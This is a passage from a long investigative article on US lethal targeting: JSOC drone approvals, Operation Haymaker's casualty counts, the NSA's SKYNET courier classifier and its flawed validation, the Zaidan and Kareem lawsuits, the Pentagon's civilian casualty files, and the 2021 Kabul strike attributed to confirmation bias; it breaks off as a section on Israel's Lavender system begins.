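Of 24 proposals JSOC submitted, officials approved ten, rejected four and still had ten under review. Approval took 79 days on average, or 58 without the slowest case, which is the figure The Intercept reported. More than half of the approvals took 36 days or less. Mark McCurley, a former drone pilot who had worked on operations in Yemen, said a strike on a very important target involved "a lot of lawyers and a lot of review." But the only criterion the study mentions is that a target must threaten a US "interest or personnel", which is much broader than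 the "continuing, imminent threat" in Obama's public standard. The National Security Council would not explain the difference.

The leaked slides on Afghanistan follow a single case. On 30 October 2012 the military requested a strike to "Kill Qari Munib", a Taliban subcommander in Kunar. The request required intercepted signals that matched him, a video lock, visual identification within 24 hours of the attack and a low probability of harming bystanders. Its "confidence level" was between nine and ten out of ten.

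Less than a week later, the Americans picked up signals from a compound where Munib was known to sleep. Their drone's camera showed five military-age males. Analysts "correlated" one of them, a man in a robe and white cap, with the signals, and the crew fired when he came out of a building. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib the previous day. Either NATO disguised the drone strike as a joint operation, or the drone killed someone else, despite the near-perfect confidence score, and Munib died in a later attack.

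### What Haymaker's figures count

The Munib strike was part of Operation Haymaker, a campaign by US special operations forces against the Taliban and al-Qaeda in Kunar and neighbouring Nuristan. Between January 2012 and February 2013, its airstrikes killed 219 people, according to the documents The Intercept obtained. About 35 were "jackpots", the military's word for an intended target killed or captured.

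The best-known figures come from a five-month period that ran through the summer of 2012.

| | Ground raids | Airstrikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| Jackpots | 13 | 19 |
| People captured | 61 | – |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |
| Success rate in the military's table | 48% | 70% |

The military's table does not show whether the 155 dead include the 19 jackpots. If they do, 88% of those killed in airstrikes were not the intended targets; if they don't, the figure is 89%. Both figures fit The Intercept's "nearly nine out of 10". Over the full 14 months the share was slightly lower, between 84% and 86% on the same two assumptions.

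The success rates are jackpots divided by missions. A strike that killed its target and nine other people counted the same as one that killed the target alone, which made airstrikes look better than raids. The measure was also a poor proxy for the campaign's purpose. According to another slide, airstrikes had killed one al-Qaeda target a year, and the group could "easily" recover.

*Details of US drone program revealed by new leaker* (Addady, 2015) notes that the other dead were not necessarily all civilians. A Taliban commander might be travelling with fighters who were lawful targets themselves. If the 219 dead include the jackpots, and all the jackpots were fighters, on these figures alone anywhere from 16% to 100% of the dead could have been fighters.

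Other evidence narrows that range only slightly. The source thought many of the unnamed dead were likely "groups of men or teenaged boys" attacked because the target might be among them. The United Nations reported that civilian casualties from drone strikes across Afghanistan tripled from 2012 to 2013, and that almost a third of civilian deaths from air operations occurred in Kunar. US condolence payments in the province from 2011 to 2013 covered 27 deaths, including at least four children, but the records do not link those deaths to Haymaker. Air and ground operations in Kunar clearly killed civilians, but these figures are not enough to calculate how many died in Haymaker's strikes.

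### "Enemy killed in action"

The military's table listed all 155 dead as EKIA, "enemy killed in action". According to the source, the military kept this label unless evidence emerged that the person was not a military-age male or was not a combatant. The CIA reportedly used a similar counting rule in Pakistan. The slide on the Munib strike listed one enemy killed while the man's identity was still "pending".

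The tables are good evidence that the military used the label for people it had not set out to kill. The account of the rule for removing the label comes from one anonymous source, but Der Spiegel reported a similar presumption at ISAF, where officers treated bodyguards, drivers and male attendants as enemy combatants whether or not they were, and counted only women, children and the elderly as civilians.

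ISAF applied this presumption before attacks, which could affect who had to approve them. ISAF's commander in Kabul decided on attacks expected to kill up to ten civilians, and a higher NATO headquarters decided on those expected to kill more. Under the presumption, an attack on an enemy commander travelling with six men would have an expected civilian toll of zero, even if two of them were hired drivers with no part in the war. The presumption could therefore remove a layer of review before an attack as well as hide a mistake afterwards.

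Official civilian counts were correspondingly low. In the year to September 2012, the special operations task force for Afghanistan carried out more than 1,800 night operations and recorded 14 civilian casualty "events". The source, who had read reports on such missions, told The Intercept that the real number was much higher. Hina Shamsi, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argued in The Intercept that the label reversed the legal presumption of civilian status.

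### Signals intelligence and the cost of killing

The Pentagon's 2013 study explains how reliance on phones could grow. In Yemen and Somalia, intercepted communications supplied 57% of the references on baseball cards and two-thirds of the leads JSOC first used to locate its targets. Those leads overwhelmingly came from single sources. The military also received far fewer reports of mobile phone data in these countries, with 160 a month in Somalia and 50 in Yemen, compared with 8,900 in Afghanistan. Much of its signals intelligence came from foreign governments with their own interests. US officials told the Wall Street Journal in 2011 that they had killed a local governor because Yemeni officials had not warned them that he was meeting al-Qaeda figures. "We think we got played," one said, though Yemen's government disputed the account.

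In Iraq and Afghanistan, captured documents and interrogations provided most of the phone numbers, locations and names for the next operations. In Yemen and Somalia, about 75% of operations ended in a killing, and there was usually nobody on the ground to search the body or question a survivor. According to the study, such operations "significantly reduce the intelligence available" (The Intercept, *Small Footprint Operations 5/13*, 2015). Each killing therefore left JSOC more dependent on intercepted signals for its next target and destroyed some of the best evidence of whether the last target's phone had been his.

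The analysts presented this mainly as an efficiency problem and gave little attention to the risk of killing the wrong people. They recommended more captures by local forces, but also more aircraft, better video and more phone interception. Members of Congress regarded the task force as an advocate for surveillance equipment, so it had an interest in calling the existing supply inadequate.

The near-certainty rule did restrain JSOC. By the end of the study period, it had not acted against 11 of the 14 people it had permission to attack on 1 January 2012, and failure to confirm a target's identity was a common reason for abandoning an operation. But the two forms of intelligence that the rule required did not always test the same thing. On the day in January 2012 when JSOC killed Bilal el-Berjawi in Somalia, observers first noted an adult with "heavy strides and slight limp" and later matched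 him to intercepted signals. Combining observation with intercepts can show that a particular man is carrying a particular phone, but whether he deserves to be on the list depends on the file linked to that phone's number.

The military disclosed little in response to either leak. ISAF told Der Spiegel that its missions complied with international law but refused to answer questions, citing "operational security considerations". US Special Operations Command in Afghanistan would not discuss Haymaker because the campaign remained classified. Pentagon spokesperson Linda Rojas declined to tell The Intercept whether the military had acted on the surveillance study's findings.

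## SKYNET, the NSA's courier classifier

The NSA used its SKYNET programme to search the records of about 55 million phone identifiers in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers, who carried messages for the group's senior leaders and might lead the Americans to them. According to The Intercept (2015), the CIA had found bin Laden's hiding place this way, by tracking a courier through mobile phone calling patterns.

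The Intercept published two NSA presentations on the programme, both from Snowden's archive. One of them, *SKYNET* (2012), reports how often a trained classifier found known couriers and how often it flagged ordinary phones. These slides contain the fullest public test data on a classifier of this kind.

### Phones that behave like a courier's

The NSA obtained call records from Pakistan's major telecom companies, though neither presentation explains how. The records were metadata, which show when and where someone used a phone and which numbers were in contact, but not what anyone said.

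Analysts often search metadata by call chaining. They start with a known suspect's phone, see whom he calls, and then see whom those people call. The courier project's analysts deliberately avoided this method and looked for "different people using phones in similar ways". In principle, they could find a courier who had never called anyone they were watching, but they could also come to suspect a man who had never contacted a suspect.

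For each phone identifier, the analysts calculated 80 features describing the user's pattern of life, social contacts and travel. One was the number of different cell towers a phone had used, which was higher for the known couriers' phones than for typical Pakistani phones.

The second presentation, which The Intercept posted as *SKYNET* (2015) with the subtitle *Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics*, lists other behaviour that the NSA searched for. Phone users might attract attention by travelling from Peshawar to Lahore and back within a month, staying away overnight, visiting airports, swapping SIM cards or handsets, often switching the phone off, or using it only to receive calls. The NSA had some reason to look at particular routes, since targets themselves had described a courier's journey. But traders and students also travel between Peshawar and Lahore, two of Pakistan's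 largest cities, and someone short of money might keep a phone mainly to receive calls.

The courier classifier was one tool among several, and the second presentation includes a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the results. Analysts were also supposed to look for "sidekicks" who travelled with a possible courier and for phones near the same tower when he arrived, then repeat the procedure with the phones they found. A stranger could enter the search by happening to be near a possible courier, though analysts also checked for common contacts and repeated meetings.

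### Testing on seven couriers

The analysts had only seven labelled examples of couriers, each consisting of a phone number and the identifier of a SIM card. A courier who swapped SIM cards might account for more than one example. As examples of ordinary users, the analysts took random Pakistani phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier. This was reasonable because even if 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random 100,000 would include only about two couriers' phones.

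The analysts' first detector averaged the features of the known couriers and scored every other phone by how close it was to that average, called the centroid. When they compared the same couriers only with phones that had been in Pakistan and had not left the region, the detector did much worse than in earlier experiments because those phones were harder to tell apart from the couriers'.

The analysts then tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree learns from a different random part of the data and sorts phones by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than a certain number of towers. A phone's score depends on how many trees classify it as a courier's.

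The analysts tested the forest by holding out one of the seven pairs, training on the other six and on random phones, and scoring the held-out pair. They repeated this for each pair, so the forest was never tested on a courier it had trained on. They then set the threshold so that the forest missed half of the held-out couriers, and measured the share of ordinary phones that scored above that threshold.

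At that 50% miss rate, the centroid's false positive rate was 20% at best, and the random forest's was 0.18%. When the analysts added more training examples, the forest's rate fell to 0.008%. The table applies these rates to all 55 million identifiers. The last column is based on 1,000 of them belonging to couriers, a number chosen only for illustration.

| Classifier | False positive rate | Ordinary phones flagged | Precision with 1,000 couriers |
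| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centroid | 20% | 11 million | 0.005% |
| Random forest, seven known pairs | 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| Random forest, added examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 10% |

If each identifier belonged to a different person, the two versions of the random forest would wrongly flag about 99,000 and 4,400 people. If the population included 1,000 couriers, the better version would also find 500 of them, so about 90% of the 4,900 people it flagged would not be couriers. With only 100 couriers in the population, about 1% of the people flagged would be couriers, and with 10,000 it would be 53%. The analysts did not estimate the real number of couriers. Anyone who scores a whole population faces the same uncertainty, including the Israeli army, which later did so in Gaza with its Lavender system.

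### How a keyword became a label

False alarms fell from 99,000 to 4,400 because the analysts added labels. To get these, they searched a collection of intelligence reports called Anchory for reports from one NSA office that contained the word "courier". They extracted the phone numbers, removed any that were not mobiles, and kept those whose travel looked "interesting" in a phone-tracking tool. They then added these numbers to the seven known pairs as positive examples, without confirming that the users were couriers.

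A report about a courier may well contain his phone number, and it may also contain the number of his brother, his landlord or someone the report's author had decided was not a courier. The analysts still described their work as courier detection, but most of what the classifier learned may by then have come from people who had merely appeared in a report about couriers and travelled in a certain way. This was a form of proxy drift in the training data.

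The travel filter also made the method partly circular, because the analysts had chosen the new examples for their travel and the classifier used travel to score phones. The classifier would therefore tend to learn the analysts' idea of how a courier moves. That idea may have been right, but the classifier's ability to separate such phones more cleanly from ordinary ones does not show that it was.

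Another of the analysts' measures, the mean reciprocal rank of the held-out couriers, did not improve. This is the average of one divided by each courier's position when phones are ranked by score, so first place contributes 1 and tenth place contributes 0.1. It fell slightly, from 1/9.9 to 1/14, after the analysts added the new examples, though with so few couriers the change could easily be chance. But the final slide gives the older classifier's figure, about 1/10, alongside the newer one's 0.008% false positive rate, so someone who read only that slide would think a single classifier had achieved both.

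### Success measured by existing surveillance

The analysts could not tell from the seven pairs how the classifier would perform on the rest of the population, so they ran it on all 55 million identifiers. They then counted how many of the highest-scoring phones were already "tasked", meaning the NSA had selected them for surveillance. The original forest put five tasked phones in the top 500. The version with the added examples put 21 there, including six in the top 100, which was 46 times what random selection would produce. The analysts concluded that they were "on the right track".

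The classifier was clearly finding people who interested the NSA. But the NSA watches people for many reasons, and few of those people can have been al-Qaeda couriers. The analysts calculated that 500 random phones would include an average of 0.64 that were already under surveillance, which implies a total of roughly 70,000 among the 55 million phones. The Intercept reported that the visible part of the list of top scorers includes supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Pakistan's intelligence service and one person described only as a "Sikh Extremist".

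Some of the improvement may also have come from the added examples themselves. Numbers that appear in NSA reports are likely to belong to people the NSA is watching. If the analysts left those numbers in the population they scored, the classifier would have ranked them highly because it had been trained on them. The slides do not indicate whether the analysts removed them.

The measure also made failure hard to recognise, because a high-scoring phone counted as confirmation if the NSA was already watching it and could count as a discovery if not. The analysts took the 21 tasked phones as a sign that the classifier worked, and reported that among the other 479 they had "discovered many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns." They did not report investigating who owned those 479 phones.

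### The journalist with a courier's phone records

One slide identifies the highest-scoring person among those who had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore as "PROB" (apparently "probably") Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slide shows his photograph and his number in TIDE, an American database of more than a million people with suspected connections to terrorism. It describes him as a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and adds that he "works for Al Jazeera."

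Zaidan denied belonging to either group. He had spent years reporting on al-Qaeda and the Taliban, which required travel and contacts that could make his records resemble a courier's. He interviewed bin Laden several times. In 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice, and in 2004 someone left another message from bin Laden in an envelope at his office. The classifier was partly right, because Zaidan did receive messages from al-Qaeda's leaders, which he then broadcast.

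Zaidan was probably under suspicion before SKYNET flagged him, since he already had a TIDE number, which suggests that the government had an older file on him. This makes the result more troubling as a test of the classifier, because analysts who saw a high score next to a watch-list entry might think that two separate sources had reached the same conclusion. But if the government had listed Zaidan because of his meetings with militants, both the score and the entry would stem from his work as a reporter. The slides contain no evidence that he was a member of al-Qaeda, and the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would not explain why he was on the list.

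Letters that American forces recovered from bin Laden's house offer some evidence that he treated Zaidan as a useful outsider. In them, he discussed Zaidan's plan for a documentary and told his deputies to influence it only indirectly. He also worried that the Americans might follow Zaidan, perhaps with a tracking chip hidden in his belongings, to find the people he was meeting. An intelligence agency might have had good reason to watch someone with Zaidan's contacts even if he was not a member of al-Qaeda.

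Peter Bergen, who had interviewed bin Laden in 1997, called Zaidan a first-class journalist and told The Intercept that by the same standard any reporter who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect. Zaidan pointed out that Bergen and the British reporter Robert Fisk had met bin Laden without attracting the same doubts. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he also said, "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you."

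### Patrick Ball's criticism and the reply

The slides attracted more attention after Ars Technica asked Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, to assess them. Ball objected that the NSA had very few "known terrorists" on which to train and test its classifier. If it had used the same records for both, he said, its assessment of the classifier was "completely bullshit". Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* repeated the remark. Ball told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate.

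The hold-one-out test addresses part of this criticism, because the analysts left each courier out of the data used to find him. But they may have tested the forest on the same ordinary phones they trained it with. They used 100,000 random phones for training and reported errors on 100,000 test phones, without specifying that these were different phones. A random forest tends to give low scores to phones that were labeled ordinary in its training data. If the two sets were the same, the true false positive rate was probably higher than the reported rate.

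Ball's point about sample size is harder to answer. Half of seven is three or four, so one courier more or less would have moved the threshold. Even if the seven had been a random sample of all couriers, a threshold that caught half of them might catch anywhere from about a fifth to four-fifths of the others. The sample was probably not random, because it consisted of couriers American intelligence had managed to identify, and more careful ones may have used their phones differently or not at all. The 0.008% is also imprecise, because it represents only eight phones in a test of 100,000. Another random sample could easily have produced five or twelve, which would change the estimate for the whole population to about 2,800 or 6,600.

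Other writers questioned whether the error rates had anything to do with drone strikes. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* cited 99,000 false positives but cautioned that nobody outside the government knew what the NSA did with the results. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that he would expect the scores to be advisory and human analysts to make the final decisions. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* said it seemed unlikely that the government used SKYNET alone to select targets, and much more likely that such tools were one of several sources of intelligence.

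The slides support that reply. The analysts called their findings preliminary, wrote that much remained to be done, and did not mention strikes. In both presentations, a high score authorises only further analysis. A list with 10% precision would be indefensible as a list of people to kill, but it could be valuable for choosing whom to analyse further. With 1,000 couriers among 55 million phones, an analyst choosing at random would find one courier in every 55,000 phones, compared with one in ten on the classifier's list.

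It is unknown whether SKYNET contributed to strikes less directly. Michael Hayden, who had directed the NSA before he led the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata," and American forces did use phones to locate people on their kill lists. Neither shows that they used SKYNET's scores to decide who belonged on those lists. But a score could influence that decision without determining it, for instance by giving analysts a reason to open a file on someone and making them more inclined to see his later behaviour as suspicious.

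Just Security's article also raises the concern that metadata could gradually replace evidence of what a person has done. Even a perfect courier classifier would not show that the people it identified were lawful targets, because someone who carries letters for al-Qaeda's leaders does not necessarily take part in the fighting.

### Zaidan and Kareem go to court

In March 2017 Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in rebel-held Syria, sued President Trump and several government agencies and officials. Both believed they were on what they called the Kill List, the government's list of people it had approved for lethal attack. They wanted the courts to declare their inclusion unlawful and to make the government hear their side before it tried to kill them.

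Zaidan argued that his reporting had produced suspicious metadata, which led SKYNET to identify him as a potential terrorist and the government to put him on the Kill List. The government replied that he could not rely on the slides because they were supposedly classified. In June 2018, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument in *Zaidan v. Trump* but still dismissed his claims. The judge accepted for the purposes of the ruling that Zaidan had been on a SKYNET list. But to infer that he was also on the Kill List, the court would have had to assume that everyone SKYNET identified was on it, for which there was "no evidence of fact or logic." Zaidan had not alleged that the United States had attacked anyone on the SKYNET list.

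The judge ruled on what Zaidan could plausibly allege and left open whether SKYNET was connected with targeting. The judge wrote that a correlation between the lists was possible, but that nothing in the complaint raised it above speculation. Zaidan could hardly have supplied more detail, since the government kept the Kill List and the reasons for adding people to it secret. He did not appeal.

Kareem's case rested on five air attacks that he narrowly escaped in Syria between June and August 2016, not on SKYNET. Two hit his news organisation's office. In another, a Hellfire missile fired from a drone, according to the complaint, destroyed a vehicle he and his staff had been using. He was sitting in a different vehicle nearby. The judge found it plausible that the United States had targeted him, and allowed three constitutional claims to continue, including one that the government had denied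 him due process.

After two months of settlement talks failed, Kareem asked the government to disclose whether it had targeted him and, if so, why. In January 2019, the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure could endanger national security. In *Zaidan et al v. Trump et al* (2019), the same court opened its opinion by asking what constitutional right could be more essential than due process before the government takes a life. It then dismissed the case because any hearing would have risked exposing secrets.

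Kareem appealed and lost in January 2021. Henderson (2021), in *Kareem v. Haspel*, wrote for a three-judge panel that Kareem had not plausibly shown either that the United States carried out any of the attacks or that he was the specific target of one. Syrian and Russian forces were bombing the same areas, other people had been with him each time, and his lawyer conceded that nobody could be certain the missile was a Hellfire. The panel thought forces on the Syrian government's side were more likely to have carried out the attacks. It set aside the state secrets ruling and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case because Kareem lacked standing. Neither court decided whether the government had ever put either man on a kill list.

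## The Pentagon's civilian casualty files and the Kabul strike of 2021

Zaidan and Kareem could not find out through the courts why the government might have suspected them. The New York Times, however, used freedom of information law to obtain the military's internal reviews of strikes that may have killed civilians. These reviews show how people watching a video feed came to treat ordinary behaviour as proof that someone was the enemy.

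### Mistaken identity in Iraq and Syria

Starting in 2014, American aircraft bombed the Islamic State (ISIS), an armed group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. Before approving an attack, an officer needed "reasonable certainty" that the target performed a function for the group, which the military called positive identification. If someone later reported civilian casualties, military staff assessed whether the strike had more likely than not caused them.

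In the Times investigation *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) analysed 1,311 of at least 2,866 such assessments of strikes between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had accepted 216 of the 1,311 reports as credible. The Times also visited the sites of 60 credible cases, about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed, and dozens of strikes in Afghanistan.

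According to the Pentagon's records, misidentification was involved in only 4% of cases. At the sites the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of civilian deaths and injuries. The two samples differ, so the gap does not measure exactly how many mistakes the military overlooked. But its investigators were badly placed to find them. They visited the strike site in one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. Video can show that a bomb hit the intended house without showing who lived there. Former Pentagon adviser Lawrence Lewis and a colleague warned in a footnote to a 2018 military study that the military probably undercounted misidentifications because it had so few troops on the ground.

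Some of the mistakes involved ordinary behaviour. Observers assumed that people running towards a freshly bombed site were ISIS fighters, but they were rescuers. Men riding motorcycles "in formation" seemed to match the signature of an imminent attack, but they were only riding. In Ramadi in 2015, a strike team saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building and bombed it. Analysts who later reviewed the video on a 62-inch screen concluded that the object was a child.

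A strike north of Raqqa in November 2016 shows how one such interpretation could support the next. A special operations task force had received a report of an ISIS explosives factory, and in a walled compound it saw white bags, which it took to be ammonium nitrate. Two trucks left the compound, stopped at ISIS checkpoints and visited a building with past links to the group. The task force bombed one truck and saw what looked like secondary explosions, a sign that the truck had been carrying explosives. Because of the bags and the apparent secondary explosions, it got permission to bomb three buildings.

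The task force had attacked the compound as a bomb factory, but the military's review found no ammonium nitrate. The secondary explosions were reflections from a nearby building, one of the people who had fled was a child, and six months of imagery suggested that the compound was a cotton gin. The review counted two dead civilians, while online reports had put the number at nine. The task force still considered the gin a legitimate target because, according to a news report, ISIS controlled three-quarters of Syrian cotton production. It was now defending the attack on the ground that cotton earned ISIS money, which is a much broader targeting criterion than bomb-making.

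In West Mosul in early 2017, American forces were looking for a dark, heavily armoured car bomb. An air-support coordinator found a car whose windows seemed to be covered. He saw no armour, but identified both that car and a white one behind it as car bombs. The first was an Opel station wagon carrying a family, and the white one carried the driver's brother and his family. ISIS had ordered them to leave their neighbourhood. The strike killed seven people, including all four members of the family in the Opel.

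Khan found misidentification just as often in strikes planned far in advance, so haste does not explain all of these errors. The military's records also made the errors hard to learn from. The assessment forms had a few fields for causes and lessons learned, but most were empty or redacted. Often the unit that carried out a strike also investigated it.

Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, use the same files to argue that some errors were the predictable result of a system that did too little to learn from them. They also describe a dispute over how to classify the dead after a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria. The military said it had killed sixteen fighters and four civilians, but it did not classify another sixty of the dead as civilians, partly because women and children in ISIS sometimes took up arms. In Pakistan, the CIA had at least generally counted women as non-combatants.

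### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

On 26 August 2021, as US forces were leaving Afghanistan, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the group's Afghan branch, attacked Kabul airport, killing 13 American service members and at least 170 other people. Over the next few days the Americans received dozens of reports of further attacks, many of which mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. U.S. Central Command (2021), which ran American operations in the region, published its commander's account of what followed. On the morning of 29 August, up to six Reaper drones were watching a compound that intelligence had linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla pulled up at 8:52.

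The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer at Nutrition and Education International, an American aid group. The military did not know his name. It followed him for eight hours because of his car and where he had stopped.

The car was poor evidence on its own. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* notes that Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan and that threat reports in Kabul frequently mention them. The address should have made the clue more specific, but Times reporters found that the house belonged to Ahmadi's boss, whose family said they had lived there for 40 years. The next day, someone fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota about 200 metres from the house. The analysts may therefore have had a correct tip and applied it to the wrong house and car.

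For *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, Khan (2023) obtained 66 pages of Central Command's investigation, which record how analysts interpreted Ahmadi's day. Accounts from his colleagues and relatives, along with security camera footage from his office, provided a different explanation for nearly everything the analysts saw.

| What observers saw | What they took it to mean | What was probably happening |
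| --- | --- | --- |
| A man at the first house hands over a bag | A possible bomb, since the airport bomber had used a computer bag | Ahmadi was collecting his boss's laptop |
| The car makes many stops and takes an "erratic route" | The driver is avoiding cameras, as ISIS-K instructs | He was driving colleagues to work, on an errand and home |
| Men carefully load the boot | Explosives, judging by "careful handling and size" | They were loading containers of water for Ahmadi's family |
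| A man shuts the gate behind the car and someone runs in the courtyard | A base for the attack, with accomplices | Relatives were greeting Ahmadi as he came home |
| A large fireball follows the missile | The car was full of explosives | A propane tank caught fire |

Some of what the observers saw should have made them doubt that Ahmadi was a bomber. They had watched men unload "jugs" from the same boot that morning, and the car had stopped at a Taliban checkpoint. Ahmadi also spent hours at his employer's office. The strike cell, the team directing the strike, apparently did not know that the office belonged to an aid group. According to one witness, new intelligence shortly before the strike indicated that the airport attack would not happen until the next day. That might have given the team a reason to wait, but its members worried about losing the car.

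At 4:53 p.m. a drone fired a Hellfire missile into the car, which had stopped in the courtyard of Ahmadi's home. The strike cell had reported two men there, Ahmadi and another man it considered a co-conspirator. The missile killed three men and seven children, the youngest aged two. According to Just Security, a later review found that video showed a child two minutes before the launch, and two children and four adults nine seconds before it. People watching through a separate CIA drone also saw children, but a communication breakdown kept the warning from reaching the strike cell in time.

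### The official account and its collapse

The next day a Pentagon general told reporters, in a briefing broadcast by CNN (2021), that the military had hit "a vehicle known to be an imminent ISIS-K threat". Central Command said in its first statement, quoted by the public broadcaster GPB, that secondary explosions showed the car had held a substantial amount of explosive material. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called it a "righteous strike".

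By then military analysts had known about possible civilian casualties for days. They reported them within 20 minutes of the strike and concluded within three hours that at least three children were dead. That day, Central Command first said it had "no indications" of civilian deaths, then suggested that the explosions might have caused some.

On 10 September the Times published its reconstruction, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser republished as *In U.S. drone strike, evidence suggests no ISIS bomb*. Its reporters had interviewed more than a dozen of Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues and obtained footage of him filling containers from a hose. They also examined the courtyard, where the walls were standing and the gate had a single dent, which experts took as evidence of one shock wave. A week later, General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, admitted that the strike had been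 a "tragic mistake".

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved. His report remains classified, but a summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". He found no violation of law and concluded that those involved had believed the car was a threat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Confirmation Bias' Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports him saying that the intelligence itself had probably been sound, but that those involved had wrongly inferred that it referred to "that house and that car".

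### How a first guess hardens into certainty

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. In Kabul, analysts had provisionally classified the Corolla as a threat by about nine in the morning, and they interpreted everything they saw afterwards in light of that classification.

Probability theory shows what they should have done. The weight of an observation depends on its likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing it if the driver is a bomber divided by the chance of seeing it if he isn't. If the observations are independent of one another, the rule for combining them is

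new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of each observation

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) that a car contains a bomb. The driver then does five ambiguous things, such as loading a container or taking a roundabout route, each of which is 1.2 times as likely from a bomber as from anyone else. The probability should rise to about 12%. If the analysts already think of him as a bomber, they may treat each act as three times as likely from a bomber, and the same behaviour will then lead them to a probability of about 93%.

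The error is a form of double counting. Analysts who believe the driver is a bomber see his container as a bomb, then treat the supposed bomb as new evidence about him. The man at the gate became a suspect in the same way, because he was meeting someone the team already suspected. The bias can also prevent any behaviour from counting in a suspect's favour. Ahmadi's indirect route looked like evasion, but a direct drive towards the airport would presumably have alarmed the analysts even more.

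Said told Air Force Times that such activity "could be nefarious" but "could also be very benign" (*Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*). He recommended giving someone in the strike cell the job of challenging the cell's conclusions.

Research on decision-making suggests why more video may not correct such a mistake. Daniel Kahneman, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky described a related bias called anchoring, in which people start from an initial estimate and adjust it too little. Aerial video leaves many gaps that viewers can fill with their initial estimate, because infrared cameras detect heat but not colour, the feed may have no sound, and viewers can't see what is happening outside the frame. Marusich and colleagues found that giving decision-makers more information, even when accurate and relevant, did not always improve their performance and could make them less aware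 of the situation.

Drones can watch a target for hours without putting a pilot in danger, which gives observers more time to decide carefully but also more ambiguous acts to misread. McKenzie stressed that the Kabul strike was "not a rushed strike", although he also said that the team had lacked the time to develop a pattern of life. Extra hours would have helped if someone had used them to find out who owned the buildings Ahmadi visited. Israeli forces made a similar mistake in July 2014, when drone operators identified several children in Gaza as Hamas operatives. The attack killed four of the children. Israeli military investigators blamed a misreading of the drone video.

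Confirmation bias doesn't fully explain what happened in Kabul. The Strategist's *Fighting assumptions* objects that Said's diagnosis neglects the mental models people use to interpret what they see. Said argued that reviewers spotted the child on the video because they were "predisposed to looking for kids", which implies that the strike cell was not.

The analysts also lacked local knowledge. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes ignorance of context as the second main error in the Times's casualty files and says it reinforced confirmation bias. Strike planners overlooked how Ramadan, midday heat and ISIS's orders to move affected where civilians would be. In Kabul, water deliveries to Ahmadi's neighbourhood had stopped when the government collapsed, so he brought water home from the office. An analyst who does not know how often ordinary drivers load heavy containers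 cannot estimate the likelihood ratio for that behaviour.

### Why the files cannot give an error rate

The military assessed a strike for civilian casualties only after someone had reported them or its own staff had noticed a possible case. American forces carried out more than 50,000 airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan over about five years, and a strike that killed only fighters would normally have no assessment file. Misidentification was a major factor in 17% of the incidents the Times visited, but the share of all strikes that hit the wrong people could be far lower.

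The files also don't record every error. Of the reports the military deemed not credible, it rejected more than half because it could not match them to a strike, often using logs that were incomplete or inaccurate. In January 2017 it bombed a supposed headquarters for foreign fighters in Mosul and later dismissed reports of civilian deaths after reviewing 82 seconds of footage. The Times found that the strike had hit three family homes and killed 16 people. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in 2020, after years of inquiries from the newspaper.

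The Kabul strike is no better as a basis for an estimate. It was investigated because it went wrong, and the same signs might have led analysts to real bombers on other days. Said called the strike unique and warned against generalising from it. Just Security replied that the strike cell had used methods the military had developed over many years, so their failure raised questions about other strikes too.

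Reporters could also check this strike unusually quickly because it happened in the capital and Ahmadi's office had security cameras. Most American airstrikes in Afghanistan took place in remote areas where few journalists could go. After the war, the Times visited 15 households in Barang, a farming hamlet in the south. On average, each had lost five civilian relatives, most of them in airstrikes, and the Pentagon had mentioned none of the incidents in its press releases.

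## Lavender in Gaza

The strike cell in Kabul followed one car for eight hours before it fired. Two years later, an Israeli intelligence officer choosing targets in Gaza said he spent about 20 seconds on each one. A computer system called Lavender had already scored the target, and the officer mainly had to confirm that the person was male.

The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the system in *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the war that began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. The officers spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

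### A score for almost everyone

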